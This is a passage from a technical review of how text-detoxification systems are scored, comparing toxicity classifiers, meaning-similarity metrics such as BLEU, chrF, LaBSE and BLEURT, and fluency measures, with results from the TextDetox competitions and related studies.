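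Surprisingly, a measure of change alone does better than a measure of toxicity, probably because a system that changes very little usually leaves the insult in place. Consistent with this, the cosine similarity between source and rewrite correlates negatively with the ratings (−0.43 in English and −0.48 in Hindi). But divergence would be a poor replacement for a classifier, because a rewrite that changes the subject or adds new insults would also be far from the source. The uncertain origin of these ratings is another reason for caution.

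### Swear words, veiled insults and identity terms

Classifiers react strongly to swear words. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the example "This isn't f\*\*\*ing live TV," which Detoxify scores at 0.9956 for toxicity although it insults nobody. A high score is correct under the TextDetox competitions' definition of toxicity, which includes obscene words.

The bigger problem is that scores bunch together near the top of the scale. Two other texts in the same paper score 0.9951 and 0.9978, although their wording is quite different. A system that removes two of three swear words has made some progress, but a plain probability may hardly change. If these values came from the scoring classifier, the relative score for a source at 0.9951 and a rewrite at 0.9956 would even be 0, because that tiny difference would trigger the first rule.

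A classifier can also make the opposite error and pass an insult made of ordinary words. A system might turn "You're a f\*\*\*ing idiot" into "I wouldn't expect someone like you to understand." The rewrite is still contemptuous, but it contains no word that a classifier could easily associate with toxicity. The competitions exclude veiled hostility from the source sentences, but a system can still introduce it. As language models write more fluently, this failure may become more common than leftover swear words.

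Classifiers also usually score a text without its context. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, for example, every classifier scores a comment without the one it replies to. A reply such as "You would know" can be a compliment or an insult, depending on what came before. Detoxification datasets contain single sentences, so human raters lack the context too, and comparing the classifiers' scores with their ratings cannot reveal this weakness.

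If words such as "Muslim" or "gay" occur mostly in abusive comments in the training data, a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity and raise false alarms. Jigsaw's 2019 Unintended Bias collection, published to address this problem, is part of the English classifier's training data. TextDetox's *multilingual toxicity dataset* also contains harmless examples labelled "non-toxic", such as "God Bless From a Trinidadian Muslim!". Such examples should reduce false alarms. To find out how many remain, evaluators would have to measure the error rate separately for texts that mention each group, in each language.

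Dialect can cause the same kind of error. People who label training texts may think ordinary words in a dialect they don't speak are rude, and the classifier then learns their mistake.

Such biases affect which rewrites score highest. Suppose the source is "My f\*\*\*ing Muslim neighbour parked here again." A good rewrite removes the swear word and keeps "Muslim", which is part of the content. If the classifier treats "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity, a system that deletes it will get a higher plain probability. The relative score partly corrects for this, because the reference will usually contain the same word and trigger the same false alarm.

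### Comparing scores between languages

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, so that 80% of the texts it gives a 0.8 probability of being non-toxic are non-toxic. F1 does not measure this, because a model can sort texts correctly and still be overconfident in one language and underconfident in another. An average of 0.85 would then not represent the same quality in Hindi as in Spanish.

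*"You" Is Not Toxic* compared seven classifiers with different scales, which raised a similar problem. Besides using the standard thresholds, it also set each classifier's threshold so that the classifier flagged the same share of comments as the reference labels did. The same method could make results more comparable across languages, but it needs a sample of reliably labelled texts in each language. It also cannot correct a classifier that ranks less toxic texts above more toxic ones.

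The relative score solves part of the problem by comparing each rewrite with its reference, but it still depends on whether the classifier can tell a toxic sentence from its detoxified version. If an unchanged copy scores 1 when the classifier rates it at least as non-toxic as the reference and, as the results suggest, 0.5 otherwise, the average of 0.73 for copies in Amharic implies that the classifier rated 46% of the toxic sources at least as non-toxic as their references. In English, the figure would be 7%.

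### When a system has access to its own examiner

A score becomes less reliable when developers use the scoring classifier to build their system. Participants could easily do this in 2025 because the TextDetox (2025) starter kit, online by 2 April, included the classifier and its training data. The test phase began on 8 May, according to the competition's submission page, CodaLab's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox 2025)* (2025). Teams therefore had at least five weeks to filter training data, train models or choose among candidate rewrites with the same classifier that would score them.

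Submitting the best-scoring of several rewrites can inflate a system's score, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the classifier wrongly passes 8% of toxic rewrites. If a system produces five toxic rewrites and submits the one with the best score, the chance that it passes rises from 8% to 1 − 0.92⁵, or 34%, assuming that the errors are independent. Candidates for the same source share many words, so the real increase would be smaller, but the published score would still go up without any improvement in the rewrites.

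The 2025 results don't clearly show systems exploiting the classifier's mistakes. Team MetaDetox generated several rewrites for each source and selected one by its similarity and toxicity. Its non-toxicity score averaged 0.90 over the nine older languages, compared with 0.93 for a GPT-4 baseline without selection. If MetaDetox had mainly done this by exploiting the classifier, a different judge should have rated it lower relative to GPT-4. Instead, the organisers' LLM judge gave MetaDetox 0.97 and GPT-4 0.93. However, this is only one team, and it may have used a different classifier to select its rewrites.

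A classifier can also shape the test set. The French data includes Reddit sentences only if Perspective, an online toxicity scorer run by Jigsaw, had rated them as toxic. The Italian team used Perspective to exclude tweets that were too mild or too severe. Insults that Perspective fails to recognise are therefore missing from these parts of the data. If the scoring classifier also fails to recognise them, the test will not reveal it.

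Developers can reduce the circularity by using one classifier to build a system and another to score it. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) does this for text that a model generates from a prompt, using Perspective to steer the model and Detoxify to check the result. On 1,199 difficult prompts, the method still produced less toxic text than a rival method with all four models tested. The gap in toxicity scores was smallest with Llama 3.1 8B (0.123 against 0.127) and largest with Qwen3 4B (0.091 against 0.237).

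The gains therefore did not depend on Perspective alone. But Detoxify's training data also came from Jigsaw, so the two classifiers may share some errors. A classifier whose labels come from a different source would provide a more independent check, as would human ratings of a small sample. Using a fixed, downloadable model as the final classifier also helps others repeat the evaluation. Perspective runs on Google's servers, so researchers can repeat an old evaluation only while Google keeps the service running and the model unchanged.

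## Measuring whether the meaning survives

The similarity score (SIM) measures how much of the source's meaning the rewrite keeps. It is needed because a system that answered every toxic post with "Have a nice day" would get an excellent non-toxicity score. *A large-scale computational study of content preservation measures for text style transfer* (Babakov, Dale and colleagues, 2022) compared 57 ways of measuring similarity on 19 datasets of rated sentence pairs. Ten of these datasets come from style transfer, including two from detoxification. Some methods count shared words or letters, while others compare numerical representations of the texts. Each can compare the rewrite with the source, with a reference, or with both.

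### Shared words and letters

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of the rewrite's words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in the text it is compared with:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here pₙ is the share of the rewrite's n-word sequences that occur in the comparison text. B is a penalty that drops below 1 if the rewrite is shorter than that text.

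chrF counts sequences of characters instead, usually from one to six characters long. Precision P is the share of the rewrite's sequences that occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the rewrite. The usual version combines them as 5PR / (4P + R), which gives recall more weight. "Idiot" and "idiots" are different words to BLEU but share most of their letters, so chrF suits languages with many word endings, such as Russian.

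The table compares the four rewrites of "What the f\*\*k is this about?" with the reference "What is this about?", ignoring capitals and punctuation. The last column applies the chrF formula only to three-character sequences, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Rewrite | Words in the reference | Word pairs in the reference | chrF formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: "What the f\*\*k is this about?" | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
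| Deletion: "What the is this about?" | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Change of topic: "What time is it?" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Good paraphrase: "Can you tell me what this is about?" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.58 |

The word counts give the good paraphrase the same scores as the change of topic. Basic BLEU would be 0 for both because neither shares a word pair with the reference. The letter counts give the two different scores, but they still score the toxic copy and the broken deletion above the paraphrase.

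### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or sentence. BERTScore gives each word or word fragment an embedding that depends on the words around it. It then matches each one in the rewrite with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities to get precision. Matching in the other direction gives recall, and the F1 formula combines the two. "What does this concern?" shares only two words with the reference, but BERTScore can give partial credit for matching "concern" with "about". In the good paraphrase, "Can you tell me" has no close match, which lowers precision even though the phrase hardly changes the question.

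LaBSE, the model behind the TextDetox similarity scores, produces one embedding for a whole sentence. The similarity of two sentences with embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

LaBSE was trained on translations so that a sentence and its translation get similar embeddings, which means one model can be used for all the languages in a competition. A copy of the source scores exactly 1, and a good paraphrase can score high even if it shares no words with the source.

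Embedding scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because unrelated sentences rarely score close to 0. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer in Text*, estimated the lower end of their scale by pairing sentences at random. With the word embeddings of the time, random pairs averaged 0.609 for titles of papers and news articles and 0.863 for positive and negative reviews. A content score of 0.86 would therefore have been no better than chance for the reviews, but well above it for the titles.

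Thresholds have the same problem. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which describes a dataset of detoxified hate speech, treats a cosine similarity above 0.70 as "same meaning" when checking an LLM's yes-or-no answers. In the Russian ratings of 2022, the human references averaged a LaBSE similarity of only 0.72 to their sources. A threshold of 0.70 would probably have rejected a large share of them, although the two projects used different models and languages.

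### Models that process the texts together

LaBSE encodes each sentence separately, so the comparison misses any detail that the embeddings leave out. BLEURT takes both sentences as one input and can relate each word in one to each word in the other. Its developers trained it on artificially altered sentences and on human ratings of translations. It can therefore learn that adding "Can you tell me" to a question barely changes its meaning, while replacing "this about" with "time" makes it a different question.

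Other models test whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. "I want to eat and sleep" entails "I want to eat", but not the other way round. If the source doesn't entail the rewrite, the rewrite has probably added something, and if the rewrite doesn't entail the source, it has probably left something out. The Mutual Implication Score (MIS) of Babakov and colleagues runs an entailment model in both directions and passes the results to a final layer trained on pairs of questions labelled as duplicates or not.

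Entailment checks can reveal additions that barely change the cosine similarity. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that tones down emotive, rather than toxic, text. In its "balanced" mode, the rewrites had an average cosine similarity of 0.846 with their originals, and 95.1% of the pairs counted as entailment. In the "cool" mode, which adds supplementary text, the average similarity was only slightly lower, at 0.827, but the entailment rate was 27.8%. Most of the other pairs were neutral rather than contradictory.

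On the two detoxification datasets that Babakov and colleagues tested, BLEURT had an average Spearman correlation of 0.54 with human ratings of meaning, and MIS had 0.50. The advantage of these models was clearest when the task was to rank whole systems. These are average rank correlations over six style transfer datasets, with every rewrite compared with its source:

| Measure | Correlation with the human ranking | Best system identified |
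|---|---|---|
| MIS | 0.93 | 3 of 6 datasets |
| BLEURT | 0.92 | 5 of 6 |
| LaBSE cosine | 0.58 | 4 of 6 |
| BERTScore | 0.55 | 3 of 6 |
| BLEU | 0.10 | 1 of 6 |
| chrF | 0.03 | 1 of 6 |

Only two of the six datasets concern detoxification, and each compares just a few systems, so the gap between BLEURT and LaBSE could be smaller than it looks.

XCOMET, another metric from machine translation, takes the source, the rewrite and a reference as input. A large multilingual language model encodes them together and predicts a quality score. The model learned from human ratings of translations and from errors that people had marked in them, so it can also locate individual errors. The largest version has 10.7 billion parameters. Protasov and colleagues report that XCOMET-lite, a compressed version, keeps over 95% of the large model's performance with 60% less computation.

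In translation, leaving out a swear word is a mistake, so a metric trained on translations could penalize the omissions that detoxification requires. Comparing the rewrite with a reference should reduce this problem. The reference "What is this about?" also omits the swear word, which is evidence that the omission is acceptable. A rewrite such as "What time is it?" matches neither the source nor the reference.

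Protasov and colleagues found that XCOMET-lite agreed consistently well with human ratings of meaning across their nine languages, and it was the best measure of meaning on the 2022 Russian ratings. They recommend metrics of this type for judging meaning, but TextDetox 2025 used XCOMET-lite for its fluency score and kept LaBSE for similarity.

### Source or reference?

Comparing a rewrite with its source requires no human-written reference, but it rewards systems that change little. A reference shows only one of many possible successful rewrites. In the Hebrew part of TextDetox 2025, two annotators independently corrected the same 100 LLM drafts. Dementieva and colleagues report that the annotators' versions had a cosine similarity of 0.89 using embeddings from a Hebrew language model, but only 0.65 using counts of word sequences. Two people starting from scratch would probably differ more,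 so even an excellent rewrite is unlikely to match a reference closely.

TextDetox 2024 compared only the source and the rewrite. The 2025 competition adopted a weighted sum proposed by Protasov and colleagues:

SIM = w₁·cos(source, rewrite) + w₂·cos(rewrite, reference)

The weights are w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.6. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), a participating team's report, gives the same weights for the competition. Protasov and colleagues gave the reference more weight because it shows how a person balanced rewording against preserving content. They did not tune the weights on human ratings.

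The change matters most for systems that copy their input. If c is the cosine similarity between a source and its reference, a copy of the source scores 0.4 + 0.6c and a copy of the reference scores 0.6 + 0.4c. With c = 0.72, the Russian average, the copied source scores 0.83 and the reference 0.89, whereas the old formula would give them 1 and 0.72. The new formula always scores the reference higher, but only by 0.2(1 − c), or about 0.06 in this example.

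Protasov and colleagues were surprised that similarity to the source alone agreed best with human ratings in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi. They suspect that raters mark down good paraphrases.

This explanation doesn't fit the individual languages well. The researchers say that detoxifying Arabic and German takes substantial rewording, which should make similarity to the source less informative. Yet Arabic and German are two of the five languages where similarity to the source worked best. The researchers also attribute chrF's good results for meaning in Arabic, German and Ukrainian to rewrites that replace only a few words, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that Arabic and German need substantial rewording.

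Other data support the finding itself. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* reports these Pearson correlations with ratings of meaning for detoxified text:

| Metric | English, with source | English, with reference | Hindi, with source | Hindi, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| BERTScore | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
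| BLEURT | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Comparing with the source works better in every row. The exact values are less reliable than the pattern because, as explained earlier, the origin of these ratings is uncertain.

The higher correlations in Hindi may come from a small number of very bad rewrites. BERTScore's Pearson correlation there is 0.62, but its Spearman correlation, which extreme values affect less, is only 0.38. The models in the study were probably weaker in Hindi, and most metrics can detect a complete failure. Tree edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sentence's grammatical structure into another's, has a similar gap in English. Its Pearson correlation of 0.48 is the highest of any non-LLM metric, but its Spearman correlation is only 0.21.

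Comparing rewrites with a reference can be more useful for ranking systems than comparing them with the source. In the Russian ratings that Logacheva and colleagues analysed, chrF with the reference had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with the human ranking of systems on meaning preservation, while LaBSE similarity to the source had a correlation of 0.03. Leaving out one system that was trained to exploit the automatic metrics raises LaBSE's correlation only to about 0.2.

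A likely reason is that the two comparisons produce different kinds of errors. A reference may happen to be worded much like a rewrite or quite differently, but these chance effects tend to cancel out over 875 sentences. Similarity to the source gives higher scores to systems that change little, and averaging does not remove this error because it affects every sentence. This would justify giving the reference a high weight in a competition, even if similarity to the source agrees better with ratings of single rewrites.

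### When a change of tone counts as lost meaning

A detoxifier has to change a text's tone and preserve its content, but a similarity score falls when either changes. Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, in work on sentiment transfer, and later researchers have repeated it. In the sentence "The f\*\*\*ing train to Leeds is late again," deleting "f\*\*\*ing" removes the toxicity, while replacing "Leeds" with "York" makes the sentence false. Each edit alters one word, so each lowers a count of shared words by about the same amount. An embedding may weight the two words differently, but cosine similarity doesn't identify which change the task called for.

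The Russian competition shows how this can distort a comparison of systems. Of the 15 entries, the human references had the lowest LaBSE similarity to the source. Logacheva and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of −0.89 across the entries between LaBSE similarity and human ratings of non-toxicity, so systems that removed more toxicity tended to get lower similarity scores. Thorough rewriting can also lose real content, but raters judged that the references preserved the meaning more often than the deletion baseline did, even though the baseline had a higher similarity score.

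The similarity score agreed better with human ratings of meaning on the outputs of a system that replaced single toxic words than on those of models that paraphrased more freely. Across all sentences, the correlation between the score and the ratings was only 0.25.

Mir and colleagues proposed masking the style words before comparing the texts. They built a list of these words automatically from texts with style labels, and their human raters also judged the masked versions. The *Review of Text Style Transfer Based on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that the most reliable measure of content in their study was Word Mover's Distance on masked text. It calculates how far the words of one text would have to move in embedding space to become the words of the other.

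Masking suits the running example because hiding the swear word removes the main difference between the source and the reference. It works less well when the toxic word also carries content. A long list of style words can hide part of the message, so Mir and colleagues preferred a short one, even though it leaves some of the tone visible. In the English detoxification data of *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, masking raised BLEU's correlation from 0.14 to 0.15 but lowered cosine similarity's from 0.28 to 0.23. In Hindi, BLEU's correlation stayed at 0.45 and cosine similarity's fell from 0.59 to 0.56.

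### A test with planted errors

Similarity scores often agree reasonably well with people's judgments, which is puzzling if the objection is sound. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, suspected that the test data were too easy, because the successful rewrites in ordinary system output may tend to be the ones that stay close to the source. They therefore built a test set in which rewrites that stay closer to the source tend to preserve less of its content.

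For each source sentence, they produced two rewrites. One preserves the content but strongly changes the style and varies the wording. The other stays closer to the source but deliberately gets the content wrong by replacing, swapping or omitting key information or inventing a detail. For example, one source is a headline about the president of China having lunch with the Brazilian president. In the good rewrite, the two "Great Presidents" strengthen important ties over lunch. The faulty one keeps more of the original wording but replaces the Brazilian president with the first lady.

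The set contains 500 rewrites. GPT-4o-mini generated 400 of them, 100 for each of four tasks: making headlines catchier, emails more polite, requests more persuasive and informal sentences formal. The researchers wrote the other 100 by hand, 50 for sentiment and 50 for detoxification, using toxic sentences from ParaDetox. Three crowd workers rated each rewrite from 1 to 5 for style and for content. They were told to judge only the content unrelated to the intended change of style. Agreement on content, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.768 overall and 0.758 for detoxification, much higher than the 0.448 among crowd workers in the Russian competition. Clear errors and clear instructions probably both increased agreement.

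The table gives Pearson correlations with the content ratings. The first column averages results from five older datasets of system output, none on detoxification. Every method compares the rewrite with the source.

| Method | Older datasets | New test set | Detoxification part |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| METEOR (word overlap with synonyms) | 0.56 | −0.07 | −0.40 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
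| LaBSE cosine | 0.62 | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| QuestEval (questions and answers) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Token likelihood, 3B model | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Token likelihood, 8B model | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

BERTScore and LaBSE lose almost all their agreement with people, and BLEU tends to give higher scores to the faulty rewrites. Using a reference doesn't help on the detoxification part, where BLEU's agreement with people is again −0.45 and the LaBSE cosine's is −0.16. A Llama 3 model prompted with the intended style reached 0.82 on the whole set and 0.72 on detoxification.

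Token likelihood is a method that Pauli and colleagues propose for taking the change of style into account without asking a model for a rating. They give a small language model the source with one of three instructions: rewrite the sentence in the target style, paraphrase it or repeat it. For every token of the rewrite (a word or part of a word), they record the probability that the model assigns to it under each instruction, given the tokens before it. The content score is

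C = (1/n) Σ log max(pᵢ(style), pᵢ(paraphrase), pᵢ(repeat))

where n is the number of tokens in the rewrite. A token is acceptable if at least one of the three instructions makes it likely. Only a token that is unlikely under all three counts as evidence of changed content.

Suppose a system rewrites the running example as "What is this meeting about?" and each word is one token. If the highest probability is 0.6 for every word except "meeting", and 0.001 for "meeting", the score is (4 × −0.51 − 6.91) / 5 = −1.79. Without "meeting", the score would be −0.51. Because of the logarithm, a single invented word lowers the score sharply. An omission is harder to detect because it leaves no word to penalize, although the word after the gap may become less likely.

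Overlap measures did poorly on this test partly because its faulty rewrites were written to stay closer to the source. The new correlations therefore show how these metrics can fail, while the older datasets better show how they perform on ordinary output. But systems that paraphrase more freely will produce more cases like those in the new set.

Pauli and colleagues conclude that a content metric must take the intended style into account, but their detoxification results support this less firmly than their overall results. BLEURT is not given the intended style, yet its correlation of 0.45 is higher than that of the 3B version of token likelihood and nearly equal to that of the 8B version. With only 50 rewrites, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.28, so these data cannot reliably rank the three. They suggest, though, that a metric trained to recognise errors of meaning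 can avoid much of the problem without information about style.

### Is an insult part of the meaning?

The objection assumes that style and content can be separated, which is easier for some toxic words than for others. In "What the f\*\*k is this about?", the swear word expresses annoyance but does not change the question. In "That idiot has parked here again", "idiot" also identifies who parked there. Replacing it with "person" keeps the complaint and removes only the contempt.

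"My boss is an idiot" is different because the insult is the claim. Replacing "idiot" with "person" would leave a trivial statement. "My boss makes bad decisions" keeps some of the criticism but is a more specific accusation than the original. The rule in the Russian guidelines that "idiot" may become "person" therefore works only when the word is used to refer to someone, not to describe them.

The examples in Protasov and colleagues' prompt for LLM judges show how small the difference can be between keeping the meaning and changing it. Asking someone why they "act so bad" counts as the same meaning as asking why they behave like an "a\*\*hole". But turning a political party that is "a gang of idiots" into people who "just dont know their stuff" counts as a different meaning. Both rewrites soften an insult into a criticism. The second also drops the mention of the party, which may be why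 it is labelled differently, but the prompt doesn't give a reason.

The people who build detoxification datasets also differ on whether tone is part of meaning. For Hebrew, Dementieva and colleagues report that the prompt told the LLM to preserve meaning and tone, and that the annotators had to avoid softening the text too much. In the French team's automatic check, described earlier, a calmer rewrite gets a lower score for content. Under the instructions Pauli and colleagues gave their raters, the same rewrite has lost no content, provided the calmer tone was the intended change.

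Pauli and colleagues accept that a radical change of style may reasonably lower a rewrite's content score, as long as it lowers the score less than an unrelated change of content would. This seems right for detoxification. If a moderator replaces a furious message with "I disagree with this decision", readers still see the writer's position, but the rewrite understates how strongly the writer holds it. Raters can't record this partial loss when asked a yes-or-no question about meaning, so some will overlook it and others will reject the rewrite.

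Asking separate questions would reveal the disagreement. In *AraDetox* (2026), a study of detoxification in several Arabic dialects, raters judge whether the offence is gone, whether the meaning survives and whether the rewrite adds new content. Agreement between raters was 0.715 for meaning and 0.716 for new content. The question about new content was useful because GPT's rewrites elaborated on the source more often than Gemini's, although the two preserved meaning about equally well. A fourth question, on whether the rewrite is as forceful as the source, could identify rewrites that keep a complaint but make it sound trivial.

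## Measuring fluency

The fluency score (FL) is supposed to catch broken sentences such as "What the is this about?", which early systems often produced. *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (2021) tested condBERT, which replaces toxic words one at a time, and found that it changed little of the text but made it less natural. One version sometimes inserted the placeholder for an unknown word. Because of its lower fluency, condBERT scored below a baseline that returns an existing non-toxic sentence, which is usually fluent since a person wrote it.

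Researchers have measured fluency by how predictable a text is, whether a classifier labels it grammatical, how many letter sequences it shares with a reference, and how it scores on a translation metric. None of these measures agrees closely with human ratings.

### Perplexity

A language model estimates the probability of each word given the words before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number:

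PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of words (in practice, tokens) and p is the probability the model assigned to the actual next word. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Lower values are supposed to mean more fluent text. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Sentence | Probability of each word | Perplexity |
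|---|---|---|
| What is this about? | 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 | 4.0 |
| What the f\*\*k is this about? | 0.1, 0.05, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 4.1 |
| What the is this about? | 0.1, 0.05, 0.001, 0.2, 0.5 | 18.2 |

Deleting the swear word leaves "is" where the model gives it a low probability, so the perplexity rises sharply. To get a score between 0 and 1, an evaluator can use 1/PPL, which gives 0.25 for the first sentence and 0.05 for the last.

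Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, but fluent text can be unpredictable. Replacing one word of a four-word sentence with an equally grammatical word that is a thousand times less likely multiplies the perplexity by about 5.6. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can get a low perplexity even if no person would write it.

*Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) scored the fluency of its rewrites by their perplexity under GPT-2 XL, an English language model from 2019. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* tested how well such scores match fluency ratings of detoxified text, using GPT-2 and the multilingual model mGPT, including versions fine-tuned on text in the target style.

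| Model | English, Pearson | English, Spearman | Hindi, Pearson | Hindi, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.17 | −0.13 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| mGPT | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| mGPT, fine-tuned | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

The origin of these detoxification ratings is uncertain, as explained earlier, but the result is hardly better for English sentiment transfer, which people did rate. GPT-2's perplexity has Pearson and Spearman correlations of both 0.13 with those ratings.

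Mukherjee and colleagues point out that perplexity can mislead when the style of a text differs from the model's training data. Social media comments are full of slang, abbreviations and missing punctuation, so a normal comment may get as high a perplexity as a garbled one. For Hindi, GPT-2 is an especially poor choice because its training text was almost entirely English.

### Acceptability classifiers

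A classifier can learn the difference between good and bad sentences directly from labelled examples. The usual source of English examples is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018). It contains over 10,000 sentences from the linguistics literature, with expert labels. The unacceptable ones contain a syntactic, semantic or morphological violation (*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, 2023). Linguists often study the smallest change that makes a sentence ungrammatical. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) gives the example of "Betsy buttered the toast", which is acceptable, and "Betsy buttered at the toast", which isn't.

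In *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (2021), David Dale and colleagues measured fluency with a RoBERTa classifier trained on CoLA. A system's score is the share of its rewrites that the classifier labels acceptable. *ParaDetox* and *DetoxLLM* (2024) use the same measure.

A classifier trained on CoLA measures grammar more directly than perplexity does, but it learns that grammar from textbook examples. Because a model might learn only the rules discussed in the papers it was trained on, CoLA has a separate test set of sentences from other linguistics papers. A comment such as "u r so wrong lol" is much further from the training data than those sentences are.

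*Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2023) shows that the classifier is useful but biased. It labelled 87% of the toxic English sources fluent but only 69% of the deletion baseline's output, so it can detect the gaps that deletion leaves. However, it labelled only 84% of the human references fluent, compared with 90% of the output of a system that uses back-translation through Russian. Translation models tend to produce standard sentences, which the classifier is apparently more likely to label fluent than the informal grammar that people often keep when they rewrite a comment.

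For six systems, Dementieva and colleagues also asked three annotators to rate 50 rewrites each. A rewrite counted as fluent if it was at least as fluent as its source. The classifier's scores cover the whole test set.

| System | Classifier | People |
|---|---|---|
| English, fine-tuned BART | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| English, translated through Russian | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| English, model trained on Russian pairs | 0.85 | 0.96 |
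| Russian, fine-tuned ruT5 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Russian, translated through English | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Russian, model trained on English pairs | 0.78 | 0.96 |

The classifier rejects 17% of the English BART model's rewrites, although the annotators found none in their sample less fluent than its source. It also ranks that model below the one trained on Russian pairs, which is the only English system with any failures in the human ratings. But that system's human score of 0.96 means two failures in 50 rewrites, so there are too few human ratings to rank the systems reliably either.

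The Russian data provide a better test, because people rated thousands of rewrites in RUSSE-2022 and a larger share failed. The competition's original fluency classifier was trained to distinguish real texts from ones in which a program had randomly replaced, deleted, inserted or shuffled words. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of −0.011 with human fluency ratings. Dementieva and colleagues replaced it with a classifier trained on RuCoLA, a Russian counterpart of CoLA, and the correlation rose to 0.354. This is a fairly good result, because the maximum possible correlation is about 0.66 given the share of positive ratings in these data. The old classifier probably failed because detoxification systems rarely shuffle words. They choose an odd synonym or the wrong word ending, which is closer to the errors that linguists collect.

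### Why chrF does not measure fluency

Acceptability corpora exist for only some languages, and TextDetox 2024 needed a score for nine. The organisers used chrF, which measures the overlap of short character sequences between a rewrite and its reference. PAN lists chrF under "fluency" but describes it as an estimate of the text's "adequacy" and its similarity to the human-written references.

The reference is usually fluent, so a rewrite that matches it exactly will be fluent too. The argument does not work for rewrites that match it partly. These are scores against the reference "What is this about?", again using only three-character sequences and ignoring spaces, capitals and punctuation:

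| Rewrite | chrF formula |
|---|---|
| This about what is? | 0.85 |
| Can you tell me what this is about? | 0.58 |
| What does this concern? | 0.36 |

The scrambled sentence gets by far the highest score because scrambling leaves most of its short letter sequences intact. Both fluent paraphrases score lower because they use different words. ChrF does not measure grammar. If the reference contains a typo, a rewrite scores higher by repeating it than by correcting it.

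Protasov and colleagues found correlations near zero between chrF and human fluency ratings in Arabic, German, Chinese, English and Ukrainian. They attribute this to fluent paraphrases that use different words from the reference. In Arabic, German and Ukrainian, however, chrF agreed fairly well with human ratings of meaning. chrF is therefore a rough measure of closeness to the reference, and the 2024 competition had no automatic measure of fluency.

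### XCOMET-lite and the mixing of fluency with meaning

TextDetox 2025 replaced chrF with XCOMET-lite, a compressed translation metric that takes the source, the rewrite and the reference as input. People who rate translations give lower scores for bad grammar as well as wrong meaning, so a metric trained on their ratings should detect both.

Protasov and colleagues tested XCOMET-lite and three larger or older metrics of the same family. The metrics correlated positively with fluency ratings across languages, but the correlations ranged from weak in German and Hindi to moderate in Amharic and Russian. On the Russian ratings of 2022, the 10.7-billion-parameter version did best, a 3.5-billion-parameter version did slightly worse, and XCOMET-lite was behind both.

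The researchers suggest that the differences between languages may come from how much text in each language the models were trained on. This cannot explain why the correlation is higher for Amharic than for German, because far more German text is available. A more likely reason is that the German rewrites vary less in fluency, which would limit the correlation.

The larger problem is that XCOMET-lite gives one score for the quality of a translation, and nobody can tell how much of it concerns fluency. These average fluency scores from the 2025 results, reported in the overview by Dementieva and colleagues, show the consequences. The organisers prompted o3-mini, an OpenAI language model, as a baseline.

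| | German | Arabic | Hindi | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.885 |
| Unchanged copy | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.865 | 0.739 |
| Best team | 0.954 | 0.874 | 0.853 | 0.915 |
| Deletion | 0.949 | 0.842 | 0.848 | 0.663 |
| o3-mini | 0.847 | 0.770 | 0.789 | 0.904 |

In German, Arabic and Hindi, the unchanged toxic sentence scores higher on fluency than any team's output. Deletion also scores far higher than o3-mini in these languages. The German deletion list has only 247 entries, so it leaves many sentences intact, but a modern language model is still unlikely to write worse German than a program that cuts words out of social media posts. o3-mini more likely scores lower because it rewrites more freely, as its German similarity score of 0.731, the lowest of all, suggests.

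Across the 20 German systems and baselines, the average fluency and similarity scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.95. Some of this correlation may reflect real differences between systems, since a weak system can damage both grammar and meaning. But with a correlation this high, the fluency score adds little information beyond the similarity score.

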